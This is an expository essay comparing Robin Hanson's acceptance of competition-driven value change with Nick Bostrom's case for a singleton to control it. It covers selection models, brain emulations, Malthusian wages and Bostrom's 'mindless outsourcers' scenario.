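# Hanson and Bostrom on whether to accept or resist changes in values driven by competition

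## What the disagreement is about

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both written for more than two decades about what happens to human values when many independent parties compete and no authority can set limits for all of them. Values here are what someone wants for its own sake, such as friendship or justice. Both think such competition would spread whatever values lead their holders to multiply and gain resources, and that these may not be the values people hold now. Hanson has mostly argued that such change is normal and that stopping it would do more harm than good. Bostrom has argued that it could remove everything that makes the future valuable, and that only global coordination could prevent this.

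Hanson and Bostrom developed their positions in contact with each other. In *Evolved Preferences*, a short online post, Hanson (1997) observed that if people like us ran a rich future civilization, we would probably approve of most of what they did with it. He then asked whether our descendants will want what we want, or whether evolutionary pressure will change the mix of values among them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) addressed much the same question, thanked Hanson for comments, and referred readers to Hanson's earlier work for the economics.

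### Selection, chance and reflection

Suppose the people of some country care deeply about family honour, and two centuries later their descendants hardly care about it. This could have happened in several ways. Families that kept up feuds may have lost sons and land, while families that didn't care about honour raised more children, who took after them. Or the concern for honour may have faded by accident, because a few admired elders did not care about it and the young copied them. Or people may have argued about honour and decided it was not worth a life.

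The history with the feuds is a case of selection, in which a population changes because some variants leave more successors, or gain more resources, than others. Selection does not need genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Darwin thought that natural selection literally acts on words, as shorter and easier forms replace the others.

The accident with the elders is drift without selection. Biologists use "drift" to mean random changes in how common a gene is. *Memetic drift* (2017), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, applies the idea to memes, the pieces of culture that people copy from one another. Even when nothing favours one meme over another, the share of people who hold each one changes by chance, and a small population loses variety as some memes die out. In the simplest models, a meme that has no advantage and is held by one person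 in a hundred has a one-in-a-hundred chance of eventually spreading to everyone.

Giving up honour after an argument is deliberate reflection. The people whose values change endorse the change and can give reasons for it.

These differences matter for both prediction and judgement. Selection, unlike chance, has a direction, so anyone who knows what produces successors can guess roughly where it is taking values. Someone who trusts reflection can welcome its results without welcoming those of selection or chance, since neither depends on whether a value is good.

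Writers use "value drift" for different kinds of change in values, which causes much confusion. The *Value drift* entry on the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, covers any change in the values of a person or community, including the change that comes with growing wiser. LessWrong's *Value drift* entry focuses more on change that nobody originally intended, in people or AI systems. A student writing a thesis on the subject asked the EA Forum *Is value drift net positive, net negative, or neither?* and noted that published definitions range from any change in values to a loss of motivation to act altruistically. The answer is almost certainly "net negative" under the narrow definition, but can't be determined under the wide one.

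Hanson has an explanation for why "value drift" sounds alarming. According to the Foresight Institute's notes on one of his talks, *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, ordinary decision theory splits a decision into beliefs, which should change as a person learns, and values, which stay fixed and on which everything else depends. Drift in values of that kind is frightening. But when people talk about their values, they often mean something looser, such as their faction's position or a symbol they rally around. Laws and mission statements have changed a lot over the centuries, while hunger and the need for shelter have not.

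In later writing, Hanson warns of "cultural drift" and offers falling fertility as the clearest proof that culture is moving in biologically maladaptive directions. *Maladaptive* means tending to lower long-run reproduction and influence, and *adaptive* means tending to raise them; neither word means bad or good. *The demographic transition revisited* (2024), from the same blog as *Memetic drift*, objects that low fertility does not look like drift in the biologist's sense. Time and money spent raising children are not spent learning ideas and passing them on. People now get most of their ideas from non-relatives, so an idea can spread very well even if the people who hold it have few children. On this account, selection is acting on memes at the expense of genes. The objection is partly about terminology, but it also matters for forecasting. The same trend can be adaptive for one lineage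 and maladaptive for another, so a forecast about "what spreads best" has to specify what is spreading.

Value drift, in the broad sense most useful for understanding the dispute between Hanson and Bostrom, is unchosen change in a population's values over generations. It includes change caused by selection or chance, but not by reflection. The two men argue mostly about selection.

### Values out of balance with the present

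Bostrom says that humanity is in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs, but hardly anyone does this. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any children they couldn't support. People evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough for reproductive success, but most didn't evolve much interest in reproductive success itself.

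Hanson had reached the same view ten years earlier. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he held that familiar human values such as comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship were well suited to growth in our distant ancestors' environment. He called the conflict between those values and maximal growth, visible in Europe's declining populations, a "temporary aberration" caused by rapid changes in the human environment.

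Bostrom expects that the mismatch would close if technology and society stayed as they are now. People might evolve a direct wish for descendants, or an instinctive horror of birth control. Cultural change might close it sooner, through ideas that prize large families. Hanson and Bostrom both point to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in North America that opposes birth control and regards fertility as a divine blessing. Bostrom, citing a 1953 study, puts their average at nine children per woman. If every child survived, stayed in the community and had as many children, a community of 10,000 would exceed seven billion people in nine generations. Differences in the wider population are smaller. Bostrom cites 2001 research in which Catholic women had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less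 than seven years of schooling.

Such figures show that groups differ, but not that the differences will last. A gap in fertility changes a population's values only if children keep their parents' values, and some children leave sects. Hanson answers that families and cultures can also pass on how open their children are to other people's values, so the groups that grow will be those whose children resist outside influence. This argument is hard to fault over the very long run, but it doesn't estimate how fast the change would happen. Hanson thought that among ordinary humans the process was slow and the world was changing too fast for it to catch up.

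### Why incomes have risen

Average income is total output divided by population, so it rises only while output grows faster than population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per person grows by about 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. If population growth also reaches 3%, income per person stops rising.

Thomas Malthus, the English economist of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, argued that wages tend to return to subsistence level, because higher wages let workers raise more surviving children and the extra workers bring wages back down. Bostrom thinks two hundred years of rising living standards are weaker evidence against Malthus than they seem. Living standards rose because people wanted fewer children than they could feed and because humans reproduce slowly, both of which could change. A couple can have at most about one child a year,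 and that child takes about fifteen years to become able to have children.

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson (2009) considered the distant future. "Dream time" is his name for an era rich enough to let people live by values that are not adaptive. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only roughly 10^70 atoms. Growth in output must therefore slow to almost nothing at some point, while groups that favor large families, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong or the Mormons in Hanson's examples, could keep growing until income per person fell to near subsistence.

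Hanson predicts subsistence incomes unless strong central controls prevent them. One reader replied that such controls will often exist, since whoever is in charge tends to restrict reproduction once it causes problems. Bostrom, too, predicts subsistence incomes only if society sets no limits on reproduction. The claim that unlimited reproduction leads to subsistence incomes is therefore fairly safe, and the open question is whether anyone will be able to impose limits.

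### Minds that can be copied

All this could take a very long time with ordinary human biology. Hanson even expected the economy to grow faster than humans can have babies, so that incomes would keep rising for as long as resources and new knowledge held out. Emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains, would shorten the wait, and both Hanson and Bostrom discuss them often. Their early papers call them uploads, and Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em".

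In Bostrom's outline, technicians would make an emulation by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices at high resolution and using software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. A powerful computer would then run that map, using models of how each small part behaves. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new machine without understanding the program. One has to know how the basic units work, but not how they produce thought. The emulation should act as the original person would. Hanson grants that some will doubt whether it feels anything, and goes on to the economics. He later wrote a book on the subject, *The Age of Em* (2016), and Bostrom returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Hanson's 1994 paper supposed that emulations would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, but the argument about numbers does not depend on that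 order. Bostrom applies it to both artificial intelligences and emulations, because a mind in software can be duplicated.

A copied mind needs no childhood or schooling. Copying produces two identical adults with the same profession, who then become different as their experiences differ. The population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and someone pays for it. Bostrom suggests a doubling time of days or less.

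Hanson uses the example of an emulated contract lawyer to show how copying affects wages. She has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist, but she will agree to a copy if its life would be worth living, which for her means an income above some minimum. As long as lawyers earn more than that, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan out of its fees and still be glad to exist. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies, each of which adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the fee, until the fee reaches her minimum. If several emulated lawyers reason this way, the fee falls to roughly the lowest minimum among them, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of the person with that minimum. A few willing emulations are enough to produce this result even if most refuse to take part, provided that the willing ones cannot collude to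 keep wages up and nobody stops them by force.

This changes values as well as wages. The lawyer whose copies fill the profession was copied because she could do the work and was content with little. Hanson expects the values of the few originals who most "value life even when life is hard" to become dominant among emulations quite soon. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people to lend to, since they are the most likely to repay. He does not conclude that emulations would become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly, just because they liked having copies, would run short of wealth and eventually lose out to those who copied when it paid. Competition would eliminate spending that does not pay for itself. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson added that wages near subsistence have been typical for most of human history, and that most animals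 live near subsistence too.

Bostrom says the economy could not grow fast enough to prevent this, even with all of space to expand into. A civilization that spread in every direction at the speed of light would control a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth always overtakes polynomial growth eventually. Between the first year and the thousandth, the sphere's volume would grow about a billionfold, while a population that doubled every week would grow that much in 30 weeks. For the same reason, a guaranteed minimum income for emulations would bankrupt any government that offered it if copying were unlimited.

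### How fast selection works

A worked example shows why the pace of reproduction matters so much. Suppose 1% of a population holds some value that gives its holders a 5% advantage: for every 100 successors that other people leave, an equal number of holders leave 105. The odds of holders to non-holders begin at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.05. After *n* generations the odds are

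(1/99) × 1.05^n

and the two groups are equal when 1.05^n = 99. That gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. Another 94 take the holders from half the population to 99% of it. With 25 years to a generation, parity comes after some 2,350 years. If a generation lasts a week, it comes in under two.

| Starting share | Advantage per generation | Generations to parity | At 25 years each | At one week each |
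|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 94 | 2,350 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.01% | 5% | 189 | 4,700 years | 3.6 years |
| 1% | 1% | 462 | 11,500 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 20% | 25 | 630 years | 6 months |

A value that starts out a hundred times rarer needs only about twice as long to spread. The size of its advantage matters more than its initial rarity, and so does how faithfully successors inherit it. If one in twenty of the holders' successors abandoned the value in each generation, the multiplier would be 1.05 × 0.95, slightly less than one, and the value would slowly die out. Children in ordinary families often abandon their parents' values at a higher rate. Emulations start as exact copies, so Hanson expects selection to act on them more reliably as well as faster. Bostrom agrees that checking each copy against the original could almost eliminate copying errors, but he doubts that anyone could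 rule out later changes as minds learn, grow and add new capacities.

The way a population reproduces also affects which values become common, as Hanson argued in a 1997 post that drew on two papers by economists. Because a child carries half of each parent's genes, sexual reproduction should favour people who discount the future by about a factor of two per generation, or between 2% and 3% a year. Hanson noted that this fits historic interest rates. Selection among copies, which inherit everything from the original, should instead favour investors with almost no impatience, a moderate aversion to risk and accurate beliefs. Hanson contrasted these investors with the impatient, risk-taking young men who dominate science fiction.

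Hanson and Bostrom mostly agree up to this point, although Hanson is more confident in the forecast. He says it follows from standard economics and Darwinian reasoning. Bostrom treats it as a possibility that nobody has good grounds to dismiss, and says there is no strong reason to believe or doubt that the worst versions are the default.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how good a future shaped by competition would be and what to do about it. Hanson thinks descendants living near subsistence will be "basically happy". He argued in 1994 that brain emulations would raise total wealth enough to make almost everyone better off, so people should accept them or at worst tax them. Bostrom fears that the winners may have no use for humour, love or art, and perhaps not even for consciousness. If competition does tend towards that outcome, he thinks only a "singleton" could prevent it. This is his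 term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, which need not be a government.

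## Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson thinks competition will change what people want, and he argues for letting it. His argument starts with a forecast of where selection leads, which he developed over more than two decades and later partly withdrew. He also gives reasons for accepting the change that don't depend on the forecast being right.

### What the economists' models select for

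In 1997, Hanson asked whether our descendants will want what we want, and pointed readers to two papers by economists. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), Hansson and Stuart modelled natural selection acting on preferences in a population that can grow or shrink. In equilibrium, all agents have the preferences that give the highest biological fitness their resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

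To see why these two results go together, suppose a valley yields 12,000 sacks of grain a year, shared equally among everyone who lives there. Families who love feasts need 12 sacks per head to raise enough children to replace themselves, while frugal families need only 10. Below 1,000 people, everyone gets more than 12 sacks and both groups grow. At 1,000 people, each person gets 12 sacks and the feasting families stop growing. The frugal families keep growing, which pushes everyone's share below 12, so the feasting families start to die out. Without anyone having to fight or intend this result, growth ends at 1,200 people, all of them frugal, with 10 sacks each.

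The same reasoning applies to what each generation leaves to the next. A lineage that consumes everything leaves its children without tools or cleared fields, and one that saves too much goes hungry to maintain tools that add little. In the simplest textbook version, each person works with an amount of capital *k* and produces *f(k)*, and the population grows at a rate *n*. Equipping the newcomers as well as everyone else takes *nk* per person, so what remains to consume is

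c = f(k) − nk

Sustainable consumption per person is highest when f′(k) = n, that is, when one more unit of capital per person adds just enough output to provide newcomers with that extra unit too. Economists call this the golden rule of saving. Hansson and Stuart found that naturally selected agents follow it, acting as if they gave each future generation's well-being the same weight as their own. A lineage whose members cared less about their grandchildren than about themselves would save too little and shrink relative to others.

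Hansson and Stuart's result implies that selection would push ordinary families towards giving every generation equal weight. Hanson, however, summarizes their paper as giving a discount of a factor of two per generation under sexual reproduction. One would expect equal weight if lineages passed on their preferences whole, as Hanson expected copies to do.

Real families don't behave this way. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, though Asian savings rates are somewhat closer. Collins also raises problems about timing. Hansson and Stuart estimated discount rates from European population growth since 1500, which assumes that preferences evolve quickly. They also suggested that harsh winters selected for hard work and saving, which might explain why people in cold regions escaped Malthusian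 poverty first. Those regions later became crowded, so Collins thinks this explanation may require preferences that formed among the first settlers and hardly changed afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the fast evolution assumed in the estimate.

Hanson addressed the mismatch with present behaviour in *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), a message sent two weeks after the original post. He agreed that current human values are probably "way out of equilibrium" and gave this as his reason for studying what a future equilibrium would look like. His position is consistent, but it means that today's behaviour can neither refute the model nor do much to confirm it. The forecast has to rest on the logic of selection and the assumption that selection will continue long enough.

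### Selection through wealth

Hanson takes his patient, cautious and well-informed investors from the other paper he recommended, by Lawrence Blume and David Easley. In Hanson's summary, these investors value each doubling of their wealth equally, and their beliefs have the smallest "relative entropy" to the truth. Relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Two investors bet all their wealth on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is. One knows the true odds, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Whenever it lands heads, the better-informed investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Whenever it lands tails, the multiplier is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio between their fortunes therefore grows on average by

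0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per toss, which is exactly the relative entropy between the true odds and the mistaken belief. The ratio typically doubles about every 34 tosses, and after a thousand tosses it is typically more than 500 million to one. Someone who bet everything on heads each time would lose everything at the first tails, so recklessness does badly too. And an investor who spent 1% of the money after each toss would fall steadily behind an equally well-informed one who spent nothing.

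Hanson took the result to describe asexual reproduction, but no one in the example has children or dies. The mistaken investor can live as long as the other and still end up owning almost nothing. If wealth brings influence, a society can come to act on different values even though the same number of people still hold the old ones.

Hanson expected this longer time horizon to win out as people got better at exchanging information by means other than sex. A reader named Eric Watt Forste objected that Hanson had compared a small set of "basic" values with the huge set of all possible beliefs. Hanson conceded the point and revised his distinction. He said that basic values and general rules for judging evidence are both few, so a lineage gains little by mixing its own with another's, while countless small facts are worth sharing. He added that creatures could work out what to value in a particular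 situation from general values and local facts, an idea that became central to his forecast twenty-four years later.

### The dream time

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson compared the present with the long ages before and after it. He expected our distant descendants to have spread through space, redesigned their minds and bodies, and split into many local economies and cultures. They would have little left to discover and much in common with our hunting ancestors, who also lived near subsistence in a fragmented world that changed slowly. Those ancestors held many false beliefs, but these rarely made them much worse off, because their behaviour was well adapted to their world.

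The present is different because "consequential delusions" have so much influence. Hanson defines these as "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter". Wealth is one cause, because a rich person can act on a foolish theory for a lifetime and remain comfortable, whereas a hunter with a foolish theory about where the deer are goes hungry within days.

Hanson gives several other causes. Knowledge has grown so fast that many people think anything is possible. People also evolved habits that serve to impress others, though they don't realize it. For example, they pay for medical care partly to show that they care about a relative, and take up politics partly to show loyalty. These habits did little harm in small bands, but they suit a large, fast-changing world much less well. Humans also seem to put more into charity, morals, patriotism and leisure when times are good, since allies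 and a good reputation will last into bad times. By ancestral standards, times have been good for the whole modern era. Professional storytellers and advertisers also now reach people all day, whereas foragers heard stories now and then around a campfire.

Hanson imagines our descendants shaking their heads at how few children we had, given our wealth. They would also wonder at how much we spent on extra medicine that didn't make us healthier and extra education that didn't make us more productive.

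Hanson returned to the subject in two later posts. In *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019), he argued that people give status for useful skills when they are under threat, and for wit, beauty, taste and connections when they feel safe. Hunters, for example, gain status in a famine and warriors in a war. He thought this explained why comfortable elites have resembled one another across history, from Versailles to Google, and why centuries of growing wealth have moved the wider culture in the same direction.

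In *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk* (2021), Hanson hypothesized that humans evolved to judge their rank by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, this was a good guide to rank because average wealth differed little between societies over the long run. If he is right, nearly everyone in rich countries now feels high-ranking and behaves accordingly, because they are wealthy by ancestral standards. High-ranking animals suffer less stress and live longer. They also tend to keep the peace within their group, which Hanson connects with the long decline in violence and the widening of people's moral concern.

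The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Hanson says that medicine, nutrition and clean water poorly explain how far and how steadily death rates fell, but the trends he cites rose or fell together with almost everything else that changed after 1800. If he is right, though, some of the values people are proudest of depend on being rich. Most of their descendants, whom he expects to live on subsistence incomes, would then have narrower sympathies, which makes the change harder to welcome.

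The original essay also uses the word "delusion" for both false beliefs and non-adaptive values, which gives its argument some undeserved support. Someone who thinks a useless treatment will cure a disease is mistaken, but someone who could afford ten children and prefers to have two is not. The descendants Hanson imagines could correctly call many of our beliefs false, but if they called our values deluded, they would only be saying that their own values are different.

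Hanson did think the present era might matter a great deal. A few choices, perhaps about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots", might permanently change the options open to later generations, for better or worse. He also imagined future tragedies about people who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons", were horrified, and tried and failed to prevent them. Bostrom would fit that description. But in the essay Hanson only predicts that such people would fail, and gives no argument that they would be wrong to try.

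### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) predicted that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know, directly and in the abstract, that what they value is having more descendants. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

The argument starts from the claim that selection favours creatures whose behaviour leads to more descendants in the long run. Expected utility theory describes an agent as weighing each possible result of an action by how likely it is and how much the agent values it. If a creature's behaviour fits this theory, then after enough selection it will act as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible relative to its rivals. The creature need not have this goal in mind, and it will act this way only in the kinds of environment where selection took place. For example, a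 bird that feeds any open mouth in its nest normally behaves as if it wanted offspring, but if a cuckoo lays an egg there, the bird will feed the cuckoo's chick too.

Hanson says that humans can think very abstractly, but that their values are still a "big mess of opaque habits and desires". A desire for sex was enough to produce descendants until contraception, just as the bird's habit was until the cuckoo. A creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out what to do in a situation none of its ancestors had met. In varied and changing environments, such creatures should therefore outcompete those that depend on separate urges.

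Hanson thinks this applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and in almost any society that allows selection. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over that government, and under an autocrat it will favour those who please the autocrat. In each case, pleasing the powerful is a means to having descendants. The same holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, because selection would then favour valuing the reproduction of both the unit and its parts.

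Hanson's argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour to motive. Selection acts on what creatures do, and a person who sincerely loves the mob's norms may please the mob as well as a calculating person does, perhaps better if mobs can spot insincerity. The calculating person has a clear advantage only when the norms change and old loyalties become a handicap. The prediction is therefore less convincing for a world whose rules stay the same for a very long time. Hanson allows for this by referring to "diverse and varying environments", but his examples of governments and mobs don't show how much environments would vary.

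Hanson also says that people misunderstand cultural selection when they think they are winning because something they promote is spreading. Suppose someone makes the colour purple more popular, and does so because of traits such as certain habits, beliefs and genes. If those traits are reproducing less than their rivals, and purple does nothing to help them, then people who promote purple will become rarer and purple will eventually decline too.

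Hanson applies the same reasoning to altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer successors as a result helps civilization now but makes bridge-builders rarer later. He asks whether civilization is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future.

Altruists who act less often so that their numbers shrink more slowly do not necessarily perform more acts in total. Suppose 1,000 altruists in a large population of constant size each perform one act per generation, which shrinks their number by 2% a generation. In total they perform 1,000/0.02, or 50,000, acts. If they acted half as often and shrank by only 1%, they would perform 500/0.01, again 50,000. The cautious altruists do more in each generation only after about 68 generations, or some 1,700 years. If early acts, such as building a bridge, make later ones easier, acting sooner is better. Hanson's warning is stronger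 if the population is growing, because a lineage that keeps its share will then have many more members to act later.

Hanson allowed for one hopeful possibility in a note he added to the end of the post the same day. There may be many possible equilibria, and in some of them the behaviour that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values that people care about. He thought the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain over long periods, and that the equilibrium itself might drift. This concession is important because it means that what selection favours depends partly on circumstances, which people might be able to influence.

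### A partial change of mind

In a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson said he had changed his mind "somewhat". He still thought it made sense for some part of an agent to know that the agent wants long-term evolutionary influence. But he compared the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to present the rest of the mind to the world. A press secretary has little reason to announce that the organization only wants to grow.

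On this view, the values people declare serve mainly to make a good impression, and especially to show which allies they support. Groups hold together partly by treating the same things as sacred. Members idealize these things, keep them apart from ordinary life, and show one another how strongly they feel about them. Coalitions help their members gain influence, and an agent that wants allies has to show which coalition it belongs to. Different agents should therefore keep declaring different values, and Hanson concluded that the values of highly evolved descendants would be closer to ours than he had thought.

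How reassuring this is depends on what someone hoped to preserve. A person who wants descendants to love art for its own sake will take little comfort in descendants who praise art to keep their allies. Hanson could reply that humans already do this, since he thinks our declared values also come from a press secretary. If so, our descendants may be no less sincere than we are, but this lowers our view of ourselves without making the future look any better.

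Hanson's account is also in tension with his earlier forecast, in *This is the Dream Time*, that "complete introspection" would become feasible. He says that the more closely others can monitor someone's actions, the smaller the gap between declared values and real priorities must be to avoid charges of hypocrisy. If agents' allies can inspect their minds as well as the agents themselves can, a press secretary will find it hard to maintain a separate story. Agents would then have to either live by the values they declare or admit their real priorities. Hanson doesn't say which he expects.

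One reader of the revised post raised a more basic problem by asking what is supposed to reproduce. Few people would be happy to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs, so anyone who wants descendants must already have some idea of what counts as one, and that idea is itself a value. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson had mentioned open questions about how much weight different kinds of descendants would get, but he called these details. They seem more important than that, because if descendants have to share their ancestors' curiosity or sense of humour to count, a creature that wants descendants will try to preserve those traits. Selection will still put that creature at a disadvantage if rivals with looser standards multiply faster.

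### Why Hanson would let it happen

Hanson's first reason for accepting changes in values driven by competition is that such changes have always happened. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he attributes most of that to competition, accident, and economic and technological change, and only a small part to careful reflection. People who are happy with their own values are therefore happy with the results of a process they didn't control. If some authority had permanently fixed human values a thousand years ago, those values would have included the acceptance of slavery.

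This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks unchosen change is a new danger. It is a weaker reason for optimism, because every generation judges past changes by the values those changes gave it, and so would approve of its own history whichever way it had gone.

His second reason is that humans are plastic enough to end up with almost any values, even without new kinds of minds. In a conversation recounted in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a post on Frank Lantz's blog, a speaker named Katja suggests to Hanson that a core of human values, such as wanting to experience happiness, has changed little beneath the surface. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be. Genetic engineering would widen the range, and emulations would inherit the plasticity of the people they were copied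 from. He therefore doesn't see why people who worry about value drift should worry especially about AI.

Anthropology supports part of this claim by showing that human values vary widely. But every society anthropologists have studied consisted of people with much the same biology, so this evidence can't show that values could vary without limit. Katja's suggestion that being "particular biological creatures" holds human values in place may still be right for as long as people stay biological.

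Hanson has also compared the long-run change in values to a random walk with no obvious limit to how far it can go. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but one on a three-dimensional grid returns only about a third of the time. Values can vary along far more than three dimensions, so a random walk would probably never bring the old ones back.

This random walk, which has no destination, doesn't fit easily with the later argument in *On Evolved Values* that selection leads to a particular one. Both can be true if culture wanders over short periods and selection sets its direction over very long ones. But they are different reasons for concern, so people who fear a random walk want something to hold values in place, while those who fear selection want to change what gets rewarded.

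In the conversation with Katja, Hanson separates the forecast from the judgement. When Katja asks whether he is fine with anything, he says he first wants to see if they agree that human values could change to any degree, and then they can ask what to do about it. His claims about subsistence incomes, plasticity and descendants who want descendants are all predictions. A person could accept them all and still conclude that people should do everything possible to keep control.

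Hanson's reasons for accepting changes in values are partly value judgements. He thinks the only way to prevent such changes is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and in *On Evolved Values* he judged the resulting risk of a "slowly rotting civilization" too great. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* similarly describes him as preferring some value drift to a "quiet civilization" that stays away from other stars. The risk of decay is a prediction, but how much of it to accept in order to keep present values is a value judgement. His remark that future people living near subsistence will be "basically happy" combines a prediction about how they will feel with the judgement that this is good enough.

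### Law instead of shared values

Hanson's most practical argument is that people can live well among others whose values they don't share. He once asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop around the same time were happy to have powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

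Hanson asks people to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Few would look for a place with short, sickly inhabitants, or choose by comparing answers to surveys about values. Most would want somewhere they had friends, could sell their skills and buy good things cheaply, and didn't have to fear robbery or violence. Likewise, a country choosing immigrants does best with capable, law-abiding people who make good trading partners. What else they want matters much less, as long as they get it by trade.

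Hanson says that if the newcomers become far more capable than everyone else, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they depend on others respecting their property. He suggests that powerful newcomers would respect that property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, because robbing the retirees would then weaken a system the newcomers relied on. In a vast, rich economy, the retirees' income should buy them a comfortable place, though not a central one.

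This gives powerful agents a selfish reason to leave weaker ones alone, and it doesn't require anyone to get the newcomers' values exactly right. But it only works if it is hard to remove legal protection from one group without weakening it for others. Legal systems have often protected some people's property while allowing the seizure of other people's, and the favoured owners went on trusting the courts. Retirees with no skills and no votes would be easy to exclude. If the newcomers could safely change the law, their values would matter a great deal.

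Even if the law held, it would protect only what people own and how they live. Hanson mentions that some people have "meddling preferences", meaning they care directly about what others value, but he expects peace and productivity usually to matter more. That is plausible for someone choosing a neighbour or a place to retire, but much less so for someone who cares what the universe will contain long after everyone now alive is gone. The law could protect all of that person's rights until death without protecting what they care about most.

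## Bostrom's case for bringing competition under control

Hanson expects that whoever wins future competition will have a life worth living and will mostly be content to trade with their neighbours. Bostrom thinks we can't safely assume this. In most of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that competition could plausibly eliminate what people care about even as the economy grew larger and more intelligent than ever, and that only a singleton would prevent this.

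### Why past progress proves little

Many people trust evolution because of its record. It started with unconscious replicators and produced creatures with minds, language and reason. Culture and technology have since given billions of people longer and richer lives. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that this record is good evidence of a good future. The name comes from Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best.

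Bostrom replies that much of the progress may have been luck, and that people are badly placed to tell. Someone who asks only living veterans whether they survived the war will find a survival rate of 100%, however deadly the war was. Bostrom calls this distortion an observation selection effect. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any creature can wonder about its origins. Everyone who wonders lives on one of the other planets and looks back on an unbroken record of success. They would see the same record if life succeeded on half of all planets. Since observers are certain to find this record on either hypothesis, it doesn't favour one over the other.

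This reasoning applies only to what had to happen before observers could exist. People in ancient Athens already wondered about their origins, and people would still do so if nobody had invented vaccines. The improvements of the last few centuries therefore still count as evidence, though they cover only a short period on a single planet. Bostrom also grants that a closer study of evolutionary history might get around the problem.

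He relies more on a simpler objection. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the trend need not continue, because the conditions behind it may change. Consciousness and a love of company evolved in animals whose brains could not be copied, edited or joined together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) added that the enormous suffering in nature is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution reliably does good. He suspected that people who admire what evolution has produced judge it as they would a nature documentary, without asking whether they would want to live in the world it shows.

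Bostrom is concerned with futures in which complexity keeps increasing but value disappears, and he classes these as existential risks. He sets aside sudden catastrophes, such as an engineered plague, and futures in which life becomes simpler. *The Future of Humanity* (2009) defines an existential disaster as one that either wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential, so a gradual loss can qualify even if nobody notices a particular moment when things went wrong.

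### Minds taken apart

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, "The Mindless Outsourcers", emulations begin by making many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate the modules of an emulated mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes the rest to adopt it.

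An emulated architect who spends a tenth of her time on accounts could rent an arithmetic module that does them faster and better, then underbid architects who do their own. Next she might rent a language module to write to her clients, and eventually an executive module that examines her goals and runs her affairs better than she can. An emulation that prefers to do these things for itself is like someone who knits their own cardigans. It can carry on for a while, but it is less efficient than its rivals, and they eventually outcompete it.

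This process might end with separate modules, vast colonies of them, or systems as complex as a human mind but organized completely differently. Bostrom asks whether these would matter for their own sake. People value corporations and states for what they do for human beings, and dissolve them without guilt when they stop being useful. Nobody thinks that deleting code wrongs the code, or that a surgeon who removes an epileptic part of a brain harms that part. Most people would care about an alien system as complex as a brain only if they thought it could have experiences. A very advanced society might therefore contain nobody whose welfare matters. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "Disneyland without children". He does not object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and have good lives.

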